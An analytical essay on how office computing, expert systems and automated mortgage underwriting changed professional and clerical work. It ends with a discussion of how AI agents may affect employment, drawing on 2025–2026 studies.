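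Professionals were already doing support work before they had their own computers. In earlier measurements, Sassone and Schwartz found that it took up about a quarter of professionals' time before the automation they were evaluating was introduced. Spending a day a week on charts or a quarter of the week on routine client contact is not obviously worse, but each figure covers only one kind of support work, and the same people probably did other kinds too.

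Sassone himself wrote in 1988 that an evaluation should compare an office that has a system with what the same office would be without it, not just compare the office before and after. Comparing a specialized department with an unspecialized one shows what the imbalance costs, whatever caused it, but not the effect of a system.

National figures at least show that professionals had less help. The number of administrative support workers per 100 managers and professionals in the United States fell from 69 in 1983 to 43 in 2002. The drop was steeper in the federal government, which *Information Technology and Occupational Structure* (Laudon and Marr, 1995) described as the country's largest single buyer of computing equipment. Between 1974 and 1991, federal clerical jobs fell by 25 percent, while professional jobs and administrative jobs (the closest federal equivalent of management) each grew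 by more than 50 percent. The paper's figures imply that the number of clerical workers per 100 professional and administrative employees fell from 71 to 34.

If the support work that each professional generated also fell by half, nobody had to take it over. If it fell by only the 15 percent that employers often reported in the Office of Technology Assessment's survey, professionals had to do much of the rest themselves or leave it undone. The ratios don't show which happened, because many clerical workers never served professionals. When a computer replaced a clerk who processed tax returns, for example, nobody else had extra typing to do.

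Laudon and Marr doubted that computers drove even the change in staffing. They followed three heavily computerized federal agencies for 20 years and found that the mix of occupations changed significantly in each, but the changes differed between agencies and did not match any of the main theories' predictions. They concluded that occupational structure is "quite stable" in the face of new technology. That conclusion fits poorly with the fall in the government's clerical share of employment from 31 to 19 percent. Still, the differences between agencies are a reason not to attribute staffing changes to computers alone, since managers, budgets and politics also decided how many secretaries an agency had.

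They also cite a 1988 account by Applegate and Cash of a company where an executive information system took over the work of scores of analysts and middle managers, who had produced charts and graphs, passed on information and coordinated with others. The company dismissed 40 percent of its management within weeks. The system saved time, but the company used the savings to reduce its payroll instead of giving the time back to staff.

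### Software that moves work to its users

In the 1980s, professionals took over typing and chart-making that secretaries had done for them. Since then, departments such as human resources and purchasing have bought software through which every employee does part of the department's paperwork.

Campion and Campion (2021), in *Research*, reviewed 247 business applications of 28 types and found that every vendor claimed its application would save staff time. They argue that part of this saving is work transferred to other employees. For example, a human resources clerk used to explain the company's benefits to a new employee and fill in the forms. Now the new employee studies the options in an online portal, picks from the menus and keeps the record up to date, using a system that makes sense mainly to people trained to use it.

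To estimate the cost, researchers surveyed a representative sample of 900 people in a US federal department with 8,000 managers and professionals. They sorted the department's more than 250 software packages into 18 categories. Staff departments had imposed all of this software on everyone else, except for the word processors and web browsers.

| Type of software | Employees who used it | Already knew it |
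|---|---|---|
| Word processing and document creation | 100% | 81% |
| Travel and leave | 98% | 39% |
| Requests for services | 87% | 25% |
| Purchasing | 33% | 33% |
| Grants | 7% | 17% |

Employees spent an average of 45 hours over two years learning these systems, at a cost to the department of about $13 million a year. The training took only about 1 percent of working time, so it could not by itself have undone a large gain from automation.

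The survey measured the hours people spent learning the software, but not the more important figure, the hours they then spent booking their own travel and filing their own purchase requests. It also didn't measure how many hours the staff departments saved. Entering a trip directly may well take less total labor than filling in a paper form that a clerk types up later. Campion and Campion accept that organizations have gained some efficiencies, but their evidence can't show whether the gains are larger than the losses.

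They explain that an organization might get this wrong because the department that chooses the system counts its own savings, while the lost time is spread over thousands of people in other departments. They point out that before a federal agency can ask the public to fill in a new form, it must estimate the burden and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget. Few employers ask their own purchasing departments to do the same.

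Computers also created new support work. According to *CTRL ALT DELETE*, a Dutch study of productivity lost to computer problems, employees generally ask each other for help before they think of contacting the helpdesk. An accountant who is good with spreadsheets can therefore become the unofficial technician for nearby colleagues. The helpdesk staff in the study attributed many of the problems to inexperience and poor computer skills.

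The complaint is most familiar in medicine. Readers commenting on Newport's article wrote that electronic medical records had turned physicians into data entry clerks. One said her husband had paid an assistant himself until his hospital saw the assistant's value and hired her. He then moved to another hospital and went back to entering his own data. Another recalled that transcriptionists used to type fairly brief notes, whereas physicians or their scribes now write notes that often run to pages.

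These comments come from a handful of readers who liked an article about lost specialization, so they can't be treated as representative of physicians or used to measure how much time the records take. They describe two separate problems. The hospital has moved typing from a lower-paid worker to a higher-paid one, as in Sassone's offices, and there is also more to type. Hiring a scribe solves only the first problem. The longer notes may be useful to insurers, lawyers or the next doctor, but someone still has to spend time writing them.

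Front-line middle managers in the United States lose 33 working days a year to low-value tasks, including duplicate data entry, pointless meetings, email and staff scheduling, according to an analysis by the software vendor SafetyCulture reported in CMM's *US Companies Losing Thousands Per Manager Annually* (2026). SafetyCulture sells software to managers, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Many of these managers work in construction, factories and shops, and some of the tasks, such as pointless meetings, existed before computers.

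### When professionals should do their own support work

Sassone's reasoning treats support work as something that a professional can hand over cleanly. Sometimes explaining the task takes longer than doing it.

At the pay rates in the hypothetical department, a letter costs about $11 in labor if a professional spends 10 minutes dictating and correcting it and a secretary spends 30 minutes typing it. It costs $10 if the professional writes it herself in 20 minutes, and she breaks even at about 22 minutes. Word processors made correction easy enough to bring many people below that kind of threshold, so some of the shift of work to professionals made economic sense.

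Having professionals make their own charts is harder to justify on these grounds. A senior marketer who spends a day a week on charts is probably well past the break-even point, unless making them is how she works out what the figures mean.

Drafting and thinking may go together, like the tasks that were combined in the exceptions clerks' jobs at Cabot Bank. A lawyer who writes her own contract can notice halfway through a clause that the deal doesn't make sense, which a typist would be unlikely to catch. If drafting does help professionals think, counting all their keyboard time as clerical work overstates how much professional time was lost.

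Some professionals may also have liked doing their own typing, as Tapscott concluded from how much the users in his Bell Canada trial typed. Broader evidence partly supports the promoters of office automation, because in both West Germany and the United States, occupations moved further toward skilled tasks where computers spread fastest.

But the average American occupation lost routine work without gaining much skilled work. The departments Sassone studied suggest one reason. Machines reduced the labor of typing, filing and drawing charts, but professionals then did a larger share of what was left. Whether a professional gained depended heavily on whether her employer kept the support staff.

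### Effort, discretion and monitoring

The share of the week that people spend on skilled work doesn't show how many hours they work. A professional who used to work 40 hours a week, 28 of them on skilled work, may take on 4 hours of support work and do it in the evening. Her employer still gets 28 hours of skilled work, but she now works 44 hours. The physicians complained, among other things, that data entry had moved into their time after work.

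American office workers reported heavier workloads by the end of the period. FMLink's *US office workers laboring longer, not better, says Xerox/Harris survey* (2002) describes a survey by Xerox and the polling firm Harris Interactive in which half of office workers said they worked nine to ten hours or more a day, and 74 percent said that heavier workloads were taking up more of their time. They blamed complicated processes, unnecessary paperwork and too much email, among other things. The survey is weak evidence about the effects of computers because Xerox sold office equipment, the published results don't separate professionals from support staff, and respondents were asked only once, so they had to rely on memory to say whether their workload had grown.

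In 1985 it was still unclear whether automation would make office life better or worse. The Office of Technology Assessment listed this among the questions that had led Congress to request its study, and invited stress researchers, epidemiologists, unions and computer makers to a workshop on it.

Computers could increase or reduce a worker's discretion. Laudon and Marr describe an argument for this from agency theory, which treats a firm as a set of contracts between owners and employees who can't fully trust each other. When information is easier to get, executives can make more decisions themselves. They can also check results more easily, which makes it safer to leave decisions to others, so closer monitoring can come with more autonomy.

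Employers tended to monitor office support workers for speed, because software can count keystrokes. Cabot Bank monitored its keyers this way, while its exceptions clerks gained discretion. Both groups were support staff in the same bank, so job title alone did not determine who gained autonomy.

Managers and professionals had more to gain when their superiors delegated to them, as lower-level managers in state employment agencies did. The quality of their decisions is hard to measure by counting keystrokes. But once professionals do their own data entry, an employer can monitor that part of their work much as it would a clerk's. One of Newport's readers wrote that physicians who fell behind on their electronic records faced official sanctions, including possible suspension from medical duties.

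## Expert systems and automated lending decisions

Word processors and spreadsheets took over typing and arithmetic. The builders of expert systems attempted the harder task of automating the judgement that promoters of office automation had expected people to keep.

A Stanford University group led by Edward Feigenbaum introduced expert systems around 1965. The group looked for fields in which expertise was complex and highly valued. Its program Dendral identified unknown organic molecules, and MYCIN diagnosed infectious diseases. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, Feigenbaum thought such programs got their power from the knowledge they held rather than their methods of reasoning. If so, the hard part of building one was obtaining that knowledge from people.

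### How an expert system worked

A programmer known as a knowledge engineer interviewed specialists, watched them handle cases and wrote down their reasoning as if-then rules. The engineer then ran the rules on old cases and took the wrong answers back to the specialists, who explained what was missing. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described a style of development in which programmers worked out what a program should do while writing it, and thought this style suited small sets of rules that didn't change often.

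Developers kept the rules separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applies them. In principle, a lender could change its policy by editing a rule and leave the rest of the program alone. Here are five invented rules for a mortgage lender:

1. If housing costs exceed 28 percent of income, then income is stretched.
2. If the down payment is at least 20 percent and savings cover at least four months of housing costs, then assets are strong.
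3. If the applicant has made no late payments in two years, then credit is clean.
4. If income is stretched, assets are strong and credit is clean, then approve.
5. If income is stretched, and either assets are not strong or credit is not clean, then refer the application to a person.

Suppose an applicant earns $3,500 a month and wants to buy a $150,000 house with $30,000 down. Housing would cost her $1,100 a month, she would have $5,500 left in savings, and she has never paid a bill late.

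The engine compares these facts with every rule. Housing would take 31 percent of her income, so rule 1 applies and the engine records that her income is stretched. Her down payment is exactly 20 percent and her savings cover five months, so rule 2 applies and her assets are strong. Rule 3 classifies her credit as clean. The engine then goes through the rules again with these three conclusions added to the facts. Rule 4 now applies, and the program recommends approval. If the loan officer asks why, the program lists the rules it used and the facts that triggered them.

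Another applicant also has clean credit and housing costs that would be 31 percent of income, but she is putting 40 percent down and has only three months' savings. She fails Rule 2, so the program refers her to a person, although the lender would lose much less if she defaulted. Somebody has to notice this and write another rule. A hundred yes-or-no facts can occur in about 10^30 combinations, so nobody can check them all in advance.

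More rules also made a system harder to understand. As *Advanced Information Systems* explains, MYCIN's rules were difficult to set up, and when it gave a wrong answer, doctors had trouble finding the rule responsible. Its developers added another expert system, TEIRESIAS, to explain MYCIN's decisions and help doctors correct its rules.

Business rules also had to keep up with changes in the business. Bynum (1995) described GECCO, a program that checked mortgages against the guidelines of the lenders and investors who controlled their resale. Those guidelines left many points to interpretation and changed often, so a correct set of rules could soon be out of date.

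### XCON, American Express and ExperTAX

Customers ordered computers from Digital Equipment by submitting long lists of components. Staff had to check that the parts worked together, add missing cables and decide where each board went in the cabinet. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a program called XCON to do this, and Digital began using it in 1980. Staff who had done this work by hand could then check the program's results and handle the orders it could not complete.

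Digital claimed that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Configuring computers is a nearly ideal task for if-then rules, because engineers know which parts fit together and can see whether the finished machine works. Even so, XCON needed constant maintenance because new products required new rules, and the program grew from hundreds of rules to thousands.

American Express used an expert system for a less clear-cut decision. Its charge cards had no preset spending limit, so an employee called an authorizer had to decide whether to approve purchases that looked unusual while the customer waited in the shop. A program called the Authorizer's Assistant collected the customer's records from several databases, recommended an answer and displayed the reasons for it. The authorizer still made the decision but spent less time searching for information. American Express reported faster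 work and fewer bad decisions, though these were the company's own claims, as Digital's savings were.

At the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, junior accountants used to take a long paper questionnaire to corporate clients. Tax specialists then read the answers, looking for problems and ways to save tax. A program called ExperTAX replaced the questionnaire. It chose questions based on earlier answers, displayed the reason for each one, and then listed issues for the specialists. The program made some of the specialists' knowledge available to junior staff, but the specialists still gave the advice.

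In *Expert Systems and Their Impact on the Firm*, an independent study, Sviokla (1989) compared a smaller firm, the financial-planning company The Financial Collaborative, before and after it adopted an expert system called PlanPower. The firm could process more information and seemed to become more efficient. It used the new capacity to take on new issues and concerns rather than to make planning simpler, much as an analyst with a spreadsheet prepares more versions of a budget. The planning task also became more rigid, a drawback that a count of finished plans would not show.

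### Why most early systems fell out of use

Published reports probably made expert systems look more successful than they were. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds, but companies rarely publish articles about systems they stop using. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, which surveyed British organizations directly, found that they used the technology very little, and often in routine roles.

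Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, examined what had happened to the first wave of commercial systems. Starting from a catalogue of commercial applications dating from 1987, he traced an important subset by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, about a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The market for expert systems turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion forecasters had expected.

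Most of the lapsed systems had not failed technically or economically. Gill found that the main reasons were managerial:

- users did not accept the system
- the firm could not keep its developers
- the project ran into trouble when it moved from development to maintenance
- the organization's priorities changed

This finding counts against the simple explanation that the systems gave bad answers. But if nobody can maintain a program after its developer leaves, the program is arguably partly at fault. Ordinary software has the same problem, but an expert system's rules also contained a specialist's reasoning, which a replacement programmer might not understand.

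*Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) examines whether an expert system's effect on its users' tasks could help explain its survival. Research on job design suggests that people are more motivated when they have more control over a task or when it becomes less routine. Using data on systems from the early and mid-1980s, Gill found that how a system changed its users' tasks was significantly related to whether they kept using it, and the relationships were all in the direction this research predicts.

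This gives some support to the prediction that automation would relieve drudgery. Expert systems did not necessarily make work more interesting, but those that did apparently had a better chance of lasting. Studying only the systems that survived would therefore make expert systems' effects on jobs look better than they were. The causation could also run the other way, since people may remember a system's effects more kindly if they still use it.

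### Mortgage lending by rule

In the early 1990s, an American applying for a mortgage needed approval from an underwriter, who judged whether the loan was an acceptable risk. Underwriters used "knockout" rules, which usually limited the mortgage payment to 28 percent of income and all debt payments to 36 percent, with some room for discretion.

Underwriting looks like a routine task, and many lenders tried to automate it by writing down the rules. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began developing its system, CLUES, in 1991 after a refinancing boom had left it short of qualified underwriters. According to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), the company mainly wanted to process more loans per employee, and it developed the rules by observing expert underwriters.

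The CLUES developers found that underwriters did not really work by the rules. Applications that met every limit were easy, but for the rest, underwriters had to judge whether a large down payment or a strong credit history made up for a high ratio. The developers called the process "intuitive rather than scientific" and said it took years of experience to learn, in a passage quoted in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019).

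GE's mortgage insurance business tried to capture underwriters' intuition without asking them to put it into words. Its system, GENIUS, divided the decision into a hierarchy of smaller ones. For the decision about an applicant's assets, for example, the inputs were the borrower's equity, the source of the funds, contributions from other people and how many months of payments the savings would cover. Experts rated a sample of the possible combinations of inputs, typically 5 to 10 percent. An algorithm then worked out how much weight the experts must have given each input to produce those ratings. The resulting rating of the applicant's assets, from "excellent" to "poor", fed into the next decision up the hierarchy.

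Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe (1995), in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System*, reported that GE finished the system in 11 months and used it on about 800,000 applications in two years. In its first month, underwriters agreed with 98 percent of its recommendations to approve. These figures come from a company that was about to sell the system to others. The 98 percent figure measures agreement with underwriters, not whether the borrowers repaid. Some underwriters may also have gone along with the system's recommendation if they saw it before deciding.

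By 1995, lenders had begun to doubt the accuracy of systems that imitated underwriters. Foote and colleagues call the approach a dead end. That seems too strong for Countrywide, whose system was evaluating 600 loans a day by 1996 (Stobie and Winner, *Artificial intelligence at Countrywide*, 1996). Bank Systems & Technology later described the company extending its automated underwriting to outside loan originators. But high volume doesn't resolve the doubt about accuracy, because a system that imitated underwriters could process loans quickly and still repeat their mistakes.

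### Why statistical scoring did better

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had records of a very large number of loans. Statisticians could use such records to ask which borrowers had defaulted, instead of asking how underwriters thought. In its simplest form, a scoring model is an equation:

predicted risk of default = a + b₁ × loan-to-value ratio + b₂ × credit score + b₃ × debt-to-income ratio + …

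The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a share of the house's value, and a credit score sums up how reliably someone has repaid other debts. A computer fits the numbers a, b₁, b₂ and so on to past loans whose outcomes are known.

Freddie Mac turned its results into a one-page worksheet that assigned risk units to each feature of an application, and it suggested accepting loans with 15 units or fewer. Foote and colleagues worked through three hypothetical loans.

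| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| Credit score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| Debt payments as share of income | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Months of payments in savings | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| Total risk units | 14 | 17 | 15 |
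| Result | Accept | Too risky | Accept |

The traditional 36 percent limit on debt payments would have reversed all three results, ruling out loans A and C and allowing loan B. Foote and colleagues say the worksheet gave the debt-to-income ratio little importance, although the 30 units for loan A are the largest number in the table. The bigger change was that a high ratio no longer ruled out a borrower who was strong in other ways. Because the worksheet added up units, it also covered every combination of features without a separate rule for each.

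GENIUS also weighed facts against each other, so this alone can't explain why scoring won. The more important difference was that Freddie Mac based its weights on what borrowers had done, while GENIUS took its weights from experts' opinions, even though GE also drew on its loan records.

Underwriters had little chance to learn from experience which borrowers were likely to default, because defaults are rare. Suppose an underwriter approves 1,000 loans a year and 1 percent end in foreclosure. She has only ten failures a year to learn from, and most happen long after she has forgotten the file. Those ten borrowers also differ from the others in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered. The patterns are much easier to see with enough loans. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with credit scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with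 scores above 660.

The debt-to-income ratio, which underwriters had relied on heavily, turned out to predict default only weakly. Foote and colleagues explain that borrowers tend to default when they lose income and also owe more than the house is worth. Someone who loses her job can't pay the mortgage, whether it took 25 or 40 percent of her income before.

### Freddie Mac's test of underwriters

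Sometime after 1994, Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 loans that its quality-control staff then found were outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours. Human underwriters reviewed all 1,000, which took six months. About half of the loans were rated good enough to buy under each method, but these were often different loans.

Freddie Mac then followed the loans for three years. Loans that the worksheet had rejected had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those it had accepted, and nine times the rate of 30-day late payments. Loans that the underwriters had rejected performed almost exactly like those they had accepted, and the Freddie Mac account that Foote and colleagues cite compares the underwriters' ratings to flipping coins.

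Freddie Mac's automated system, Loan Prospector, also did well on the same loans. In the table, a delinquency rate of 1 is the average for the whole sample.

| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Relative rate of 90-day delinquency among accepted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | About 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | More than 87% | 0.70 |

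About 24 percent of the loans were accepted by both the underwriters and the 1995 version. If each had accepted loans at random, at the same rates, the overlap would have been 23 percent. The machine's decisions on these loans therefore had almost nothing to do with the underwriters' decisions, so it wasn't refining their judgement.

The test was less fair to the underwriters than it looks. A lender had already approved every loan in it, so the sample left out the applications that any underwriter would have turned down. The loans came from one lender and one program for lower-income buyers, and Freddie Mac had an interest in the result. The 2000 version also drew on later data, perhaps including these loans. Even so, a difference this large on real defaults is much better evidence than GENIUS's 98 percent agreement rate. It shows that people were poor judges of borderline loans, even though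 these were the loans thought to need human judgement.

Scoring had weaknesses too. Golibersuch and colleagues had rejected it for GENIUS partly because it relies on past data and can't easily account for expected changes in the economy. It also gave customers a number instead of reasons. The first objection looked more serious after the housing crash of the late 2000s. In American Banker's *Mortgage Industry's Need for Speed Played Big Role in Crisis*, a former Freddie Mac employee traced the roots of the crisis to Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's rival system. Foote and colleagues disagree. They find that mortgages grew proportionally across all income groups during the 2000s boom, and they blame a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising.

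Johnson and Tzur-Ilan give the technology a larger role. They estimate that its spread could account for a 16 percent rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005, though this assumes that later adopters had the same effect as early ones. They also find that house prices moved more closely together in places whose lenders used the same system. Thousands of lenders relying on one model all make the same mistakes, whereas individual underwriters make different ones that partly cancel out.

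### Speed, cost and the work left to underwriters

Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector in 1995, and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines. By 1997, Fannie Mae had started to apply rules much like Freddie Mac's, and its paper *Desktop Underwriter* described the product as an expert system that used both heuristics and statistics.

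For a couple of years, some lenders used automated systems with new rules while others' systems still used the old ones. Lenders mostly chose the system of whichever company they already sold loans to, so the two groups are reasonably comparable. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that adopting Loan Prospector instead of Desktop Underwriter raised the share of loans worth more than 2.5 times the borrower's income by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 22 percent.

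Each system saved only a modest amount of time. Early users of Loan Prospector took 3.6 fewer days than similar lenders to get from application to closing on home purchases, and 11.3 fewer days to turn an application down. The savings for Desktop Underwriter were somewhat smaller. Much of the work of making a loan, such as collecting documents and agreeing on a closing date, lay outside the task the software automated.

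Foote and colleagues found a bigger change in refinancing, which took about 10 fewer business days after the mid-1990s than before, but no such fall for purchase loans. The two results can both be right, because theirs covers the whole market while the other compares adopters with other lenders. The market-wide figure also reflects other technology, since lenders ran fewer than a quarter of eligible loans through the two systems in early 1997.

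Cost savings were slow to appear. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. One lender told a trade publication that the system "doesn't appear to net any cost saving" after fees. Use rose sharply during the refinancing boom of 1998, when lenders would otherwise have had to hire large numbers of underwriters. By 2002, lenders made about two-thirds of home mortgages through automated systems, according to *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

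Underwriters still handled the applications that the software did not approve. Loan Prospector rated most ordinary loans "accept" or "caution", and a loan marked "caution" could go ahead if a person approved it. GENIUS sorted applications more finely, into "approve", "minor review", "in-depth review" and "decline". Freddie Mac also told lenders in 1995 how closely their underwriters should examine borrowers with different credit scores. Underwriters could therefore spend less time on easy files and more on difficult ones, much as the promoters of office automation had promised.

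Loan Prospector then left a smaller share of loans for people to review. On Freddie Mac's test loans, the 1995 version would have left 55 percent, and the 2000 version less than 13 percent. Those loans were riskier than average, so the shares for ordinary applications were probably lower in both years. The share of test loans left for review fell by more than three-quarters in five years, but underwriters' workload may have fallen less, because the number of home-purchase loans grew steadily until 2005 and the remaining files may have taken longer to review. These figures can't show whether the number of underwriters rose or fell.

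### Whose judgement computers replaced

In *Computerization and Wage Dispersion* (1997; journal version 1999), Bresnahan argued that computers replaced human decisions only in a limited range of tasks, mostly in low- and middle-skill office work, and rarely replaced highly skilled workers. He attributed the rising demand for highly skilled workers to broad changes in how firms operated, and saw computers as only one cause of those changes.

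He also thought it mattered little whether skilled people became more productive by using computers themselves. This view differs from Krueger's and fits better with the French evidence on computer users' pay.

ExperTAX and the Authorizer's Assistant fit Bresnahan's argument fairly well. Coopers & Lybrand automated part of its junior accountants' work and left the advice to specialists, while American Express helped its authorizers with decisions they made many times a day. Mortgage underwriting is harder to classify. It took years to learn, which suggests a skilled job, yet computers took over most of it within a decade.

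Underwriters had plenty of experience, but on borderline loans it apparently didn't help them predict who would default. Lenders could automate lending decisions because they had made the same kind of decision thousands of times, recorded the facts in a standard form and eventually found out who had repaid. A tax specialist advising a company on an unusual merger lacks repeated cases, standard records and known outcomes to learn from, and so does a computer trained on her work.

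The effect on underwriters' pay is even less clear than the effect on their numbers. GE wanted GENIUS to help underwriters at every level of experience match the best experts, and expected new staff to need less training. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, giving underwriters that help should have lowered experienced underwriters' pay, while automating only the easy files should have raised it.

Very little of this research can settle the question. Gill recorded whether systems survived, Golibersuch and colleagues counted applications and agreement rates, and Freddie Mac tracked defaults. Later economists studying automated underwriting focused mainly on borrowers and house prices, not on underwriters' jobs or pay.

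## Which parts of the record apply to advanced AI

Freddie Mac's scoring system learned from past loans which borrowers were likely to default, but statisticians chose the facts it could use. Current AI systems learn from examples with much less direction and can do many tasks that earlier office computers couldn't, so a forecaster can't assume they will affect work in the same way. The effects of earlier office automation depended on five conditions.

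| Condition | What happened in offices while it held |
|---|---|
| Machines needed explicit rules | Computers took over typing and ledger posting, and left persuasion and diagnosis to people |
| People had to do the remaining tasks | Employers built new jobs out of those tasks, and some of the jobs paid more |
| Adoption took decades | Many occupations shrank slowly enough for firms to rely on people leaving |
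| Demand could expand | Cheaper branches helped keep bank tellers employed for years |
| New work needed human skills | New professional jobs appeared while clerical jobs became scarcer |

### Machines that learn without explicit rules

Office computers needed explicit rules, so they could not take over tasks that people do without being able to explain how, such as recognizing a friend's face in a baby photograph. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson write that AI has arguably overcome this limit, because it learns from examples and acquires abilities that nobody explicitly engineered.

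Older statistical systems also learned from data, but only within limits that their designers set. Autor and Thompson give the example of a medical program that diagnoses from ten variables. It can learn how much weight to give each variable, but it can't discover that an eleventh one matters. Modern systems can find relevant variables that their designers didn't specify, including in text, images or sound.

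The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks no longer shows which tasks are safe from automation. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane listed legal writing, persuasion and medical diagnosis among the tasks that computers could not take over, which was true at the time. AI systems now do all three. They also do original mathematics, for which nobody has written down complete rules. In October 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

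A lack of similar past cases protects skilled work from automation less than it once did. A model that has learned from tax law, court decisions and textbooks can apply them to an unusual merger, much as a newly trained adviser does.

Users of expert systems could ask which rules had led to a recommendation, an advantage that AI has lost. Autor and Thompson point out that AI systems mostly can't communicate to people what they have learned, which Autor calls "Polanyi's revenge". An employer has to test such a system's results to find out whether it is reliable.

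### Agents and the work left to people

A word processor could retype a page, but a person had to decide what the letter should say, send it and deal with the reply. An AI agent is a program that can handle a whole sequence like this. Given a goal, it chooses the steps, uses other software to carry them out and changes course when something goes wrong. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, found a steady exponential increase in the length of the tasks that models could finish, measured by how long the tasks take people.

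Some of the best current evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

| Time a person would need | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

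Researchers may have changed what they gave the agents during those seven months, so the increase may not come only from improvement in the agents. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of assignments to write the code that runs finished models for users.

An AI agent can change a job even if it succeeds less than half the time. For example, a researcher might have a three-hour task that takes her 15 minutes to explain to an agent, plus 30 minutes to check the result. If the agent fails, she does the whole task herself.

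| Agent's success rate | Her expected time on the task | Share of that time spent explaining and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.06 hours | 25% |
| 46% | 2.37 hours | 32% |
| 90% | 1.05 hours | 71% |

The agent wastes a little of her time at March's success rate and saves about a fifth of it at October's. If checking took two hours instead of 30 minutes, she would lose time even at the October rate. OpenAI's researchers had this kind of problem in mind when they complained about "AI slop", and they also criticized the agents' research judgement.

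Checking is one task that agents have created for people, and it can be substantial. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised 14 others the same day. But checking won't necessarily stay with people, because an agent can test another agent's code and software can check a formal proof.

Work that depends on judgement may also be automated. OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas from the development of its model GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

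Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude produced, so the exact percentage is uncertain. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer, who only had to decide whether to put the repair into use.

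At Cabot Bank, managers had to find people for every task that the check-imaging system couldn't do. An employer with capable AI agents can give many of the leftover tasks to another agent. People still have to do a task if it involves physical work, if the law requires a person to be responsible, or if customers insist on a human. These reasons protect some tasks better than others, and none depends on the task being difficult.

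### How quickly AI is changing employment

Firms took about two decades to put a computer on most office desks, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the full benefits took years more to appear. AI can spread faster because office workers already have the equipment. At OpenAI, a typical researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. A company that builds AI is an extreme case, though, and its staff can adapt their work to a new tool more easily than staff at a hospital or an insurer.

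Organizational problems can still delay adoption, as they did when firms abandoned working expert systems for managerial reasons. A firm that buys an AI system has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain staff and reorganize the work around it.

So far, AI's total effect on employment is hard to see. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compared how quickly the mix of American occupations changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with how quickly it changed during earlier periods of technological change. The mix was changing somewhat faster than in those periods, but the difference was not large and had begun before AI was widely used. The paper found no sign that measures of AI exposure were related to employment or unemployment. In June 2026, Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* reported that the researchers still saw no major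 unemployment from AI and thought its effect resembled that of the internet's early days.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because the 2025 report covered only 33 months, according to its researchers' summary for Brookings. Between 1983 and 2002, office support's share of American jobs fell by 3 percentage points, or less than half a point every 33 months on average. A similar change now could easily go unnoticed in national data. The comparison also counts job titles, so it misses changes within them, which made up most of the change Atalay and colleagues found in newspaper ads. If a lawyer delegates half of her work to an AI system, the occupational mix stays the same.

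Digital Applied (2026), a business guide, reports two other studies that found little change. Economists at Anthropic found no detectable increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms and found no significant effect of AI tools on wages or hours. The Danish study covers tools that workers adopted in 2023 and 2024, before agents could finish tasks that take several hours.

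Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest American payroll company and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automated tasks rather than helping people do them.

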